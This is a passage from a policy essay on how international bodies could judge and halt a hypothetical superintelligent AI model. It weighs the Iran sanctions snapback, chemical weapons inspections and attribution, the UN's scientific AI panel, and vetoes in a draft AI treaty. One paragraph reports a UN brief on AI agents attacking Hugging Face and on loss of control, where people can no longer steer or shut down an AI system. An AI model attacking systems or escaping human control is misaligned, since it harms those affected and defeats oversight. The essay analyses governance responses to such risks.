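The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any remaining party to the deal report a serious breach. UN sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

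This procedure reversed the effect of the veto, so that disagreement led to sanctions instead of inaction. An AI treaty could do the same by keeping a halt in place until the Security Council voted to lift it. But the five permanent members accepted this for Iran, not for themselves. Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, and either country could veto council action against its own companies.

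### The chemical weapons secretariat

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, has 193 member states. Inspectors employed by its technical secretariat visit declared factories and have verified the destruction of stockpiles. A 41-member Executive Council supervises the secretariat, and all member states meet in a conference.

At first the secretariat could report that a chemical weapon had been used but not who had used it. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team with the UN to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. Britain and its allies then took the question to the organisation's conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted by 82 to 24, more than the two-thirds it needed, to have the secretariat name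 the perpetrators.

The secretariat's new investigation team reported in April 2020 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. The team is not a court, and that standard is well below criminal proof. A year later the conference suspended Syria's voting rights, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The penalty was mild, but the case shows that a secretariat can name a state as responsible even when a great power objects. The team's finding was also easier to make than one about K would be, because the investigators asked who had dropped a particular weapon, whereas experts could agree on all the facts about K and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

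The organisation also has a much stronger power, the challenge inspection, which no state has used. Any member may demand one at any site in another member state. The Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours, and the accusing and accused states can't take part in the decision. The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets but can't refuse the inspection.

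Governments have probably held back from requesting inspections because a request is a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or dishonest, and it may have exposed an intelligence source. The target may also demand an inspection in return. Some governments prefer to raise their doubts privately, which may work but leaves everyone else uninformed. An AI treaty could make inspections less accusatory by choosing some sites at random.

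Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on these, but their council would have to approve each one by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Inspectors would get in within 24 hours of approval, whereas the chemical weapons rules give a state up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site. The shorter wait is sensible because a company could delete K's weights in minutes, though hiding thousands of chips would be much harder.

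### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The United Nations has a body of AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave it 40 members and the job of assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It publishes an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and may add briefs on particular topics. Its work excludes military AI.

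If the panel declared a system superintelligent, the declaration would have no legal effect, and the panel can't order a halt or demand access to a model. It could tell governments that published evidence points to a dangerous level of ability. But K's developer hasn't published anything about K, so the panel would have little to assess unless the developer or an evaluator gave it evidence.

Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General chose 40 of more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, the Inquirer reported. The General Assembly appointed the 40 on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews (2026). Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian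 nominee's links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, might create a conflict of interest, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which gives them political weight but takes a long time. The UN's AI panel does not need this approval for its findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* put the climate panel's full cycle at six to seven years. It also noted that four of the AI panel's 40 members hold their main posts at large American technology companies, although governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of the industry.

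The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported its warning that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. In September the panel's first brief examined the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The brief concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

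The brief came out within months of the incident, which is fast for an international body. The panel could therefore help rival governments agree on what happened in a public case, but it would be poorly suited to ruling on a secret one. Its future is also uncertain, because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms in the session that begins in September 2027.

### Votes, vetoes and national quotas

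The rules of these bodies differ most in how much say they give to the state under suspicion.

| Procedure | Who decides | Votes needed | Can the accused state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA finding of non-compliance | 35 governments | A majority of votes cast | No |
| Security Council sanctions | 15 governments | Nine, with no veto | Yes, if it is a permanent member |
| Naming a chemical attacker | The secretariat's investigators | None | No |
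| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The state that requests it | None, but 31 of 41 council members can stop it | No |
| Scher draft: violation or challenge inspection | The United States and China | Both | Yes, if it is the United States or China |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | AI safety institutes | Not specified | Unclear |

Scher and colleagues say their council is modelled on the IAEA's Board, but they give the United States and China a veto, which no member of the Board has. China voted against the Board's finding on Iran, so the finding would have failed under their rule. They accept the veto because they think no agreement can work unless both countries join, and neither would join if it could be outvoted. They are probably right, but with the veto, the council could act only against smaller countries, or against either of the two if it agreed it was at fault. A French developer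 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized training run, and France would have no vote.

A panel of experts could make the technical finding before any government votes, much as the WHO assesses a drug before the states on the UN's drugs commission decide. National quotas make a panel more acceptable but exclude some experts. The UN's scientific panel on AI has two American members, although most leading AI companies are American. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists a nominee from Saint Kitts and Nevis. Choosing members by nationality seems fair for a report on how AI affects the world, but would be harder to defend for a test of K's abilities.

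Quotas also don't stop members from voting in their country's interest. Suppose a panel of nine has two Americans, two Chinese members and five others, and needs six votes to find K superintelligent. If all nine judge honestly and independently and are each right 70% of the time, they identify about 73% of superintelligent systems, as before. If the two Americans always vote to clear American systems, six of the other seven must vote to find such a system superintelligent, and the panel identifies only 33% of the American systems that are. If the two Chinese members always vote against American systems, the two biases partly cancel out and the figure rises to 53%.

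Excluding all four and requiring four votes from the remaining five gives the same 53%. A panel would therefore lose nothing by excluding members whose votes are already certain, and other governments would find the result easier to believe. If those members were honest, excluding them would remove useful votes, since they probably include the people who know most about frontier models, but they could still give evidence and answer questions.

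The head of the secretariat also needs protection. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the first director-general of the chemical weapons body, in the middle of his term. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Under the Scher draft, neither government could remove the director-general alone, because the council would need consensus, but either could refuse to reappoint one who had offended it.

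### Using a finding against a rival

Under the conditional treaty, a finding against K would pause K, but the text doesn't require a pause for a slightly weaker Chinese model. The Chinese developer could use the time to catch up, which would give its government a reason to press for a strict reading of K's test results. The treaty's main protection is that the Chinese model would later face the same tests. That would help only if the tests were equally strict and the Chinese model was paused before it overtook K.

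The Scher draft deals with this better because its training limits apply to every country from the start, so nobody has to single out K. The secretariat's power to pause a class of training runs could also cover K's closest competitors. To reassure the two main rivals, the secretariat would have to pass all its information to both, and each could run its own checks. Both the state requesting a challenge inspection and the state receiving it would have to approve the inspectors.

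Even equal limits would set some countries back more than others. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up America's lead in AI, so an American president might see the treaty as a way of stopping the United States. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, which can only write reports, an American diplomat said the country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", the Inquirer reported.

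The draft's provision for protective actions is the one a powerful state could most easily misuse. A state with credible evidence that another was building superintelligence could attack the other state's data centres as a last resort, without the council's prior approval. The council would review the attack afterwards but could condemn it only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto any condemnation of its own attack. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks it must to survive, and that written conditions at least make abuse easier to recognise. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the threat had gone.

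The chemical weapons rule suggests a partial remedy, leaving both the accuser and the accused out of the vote. To decide a dispute between the United States and China, the council would then need other members. A treaty could also make any halt of K apply automatically to every model that scored close to K on a shared set of tests, so that no government gained a lead by accusing another. Both changes would make a finding more credible to third countries, but the United States and China would have to accept them, and they have the most power to lose.
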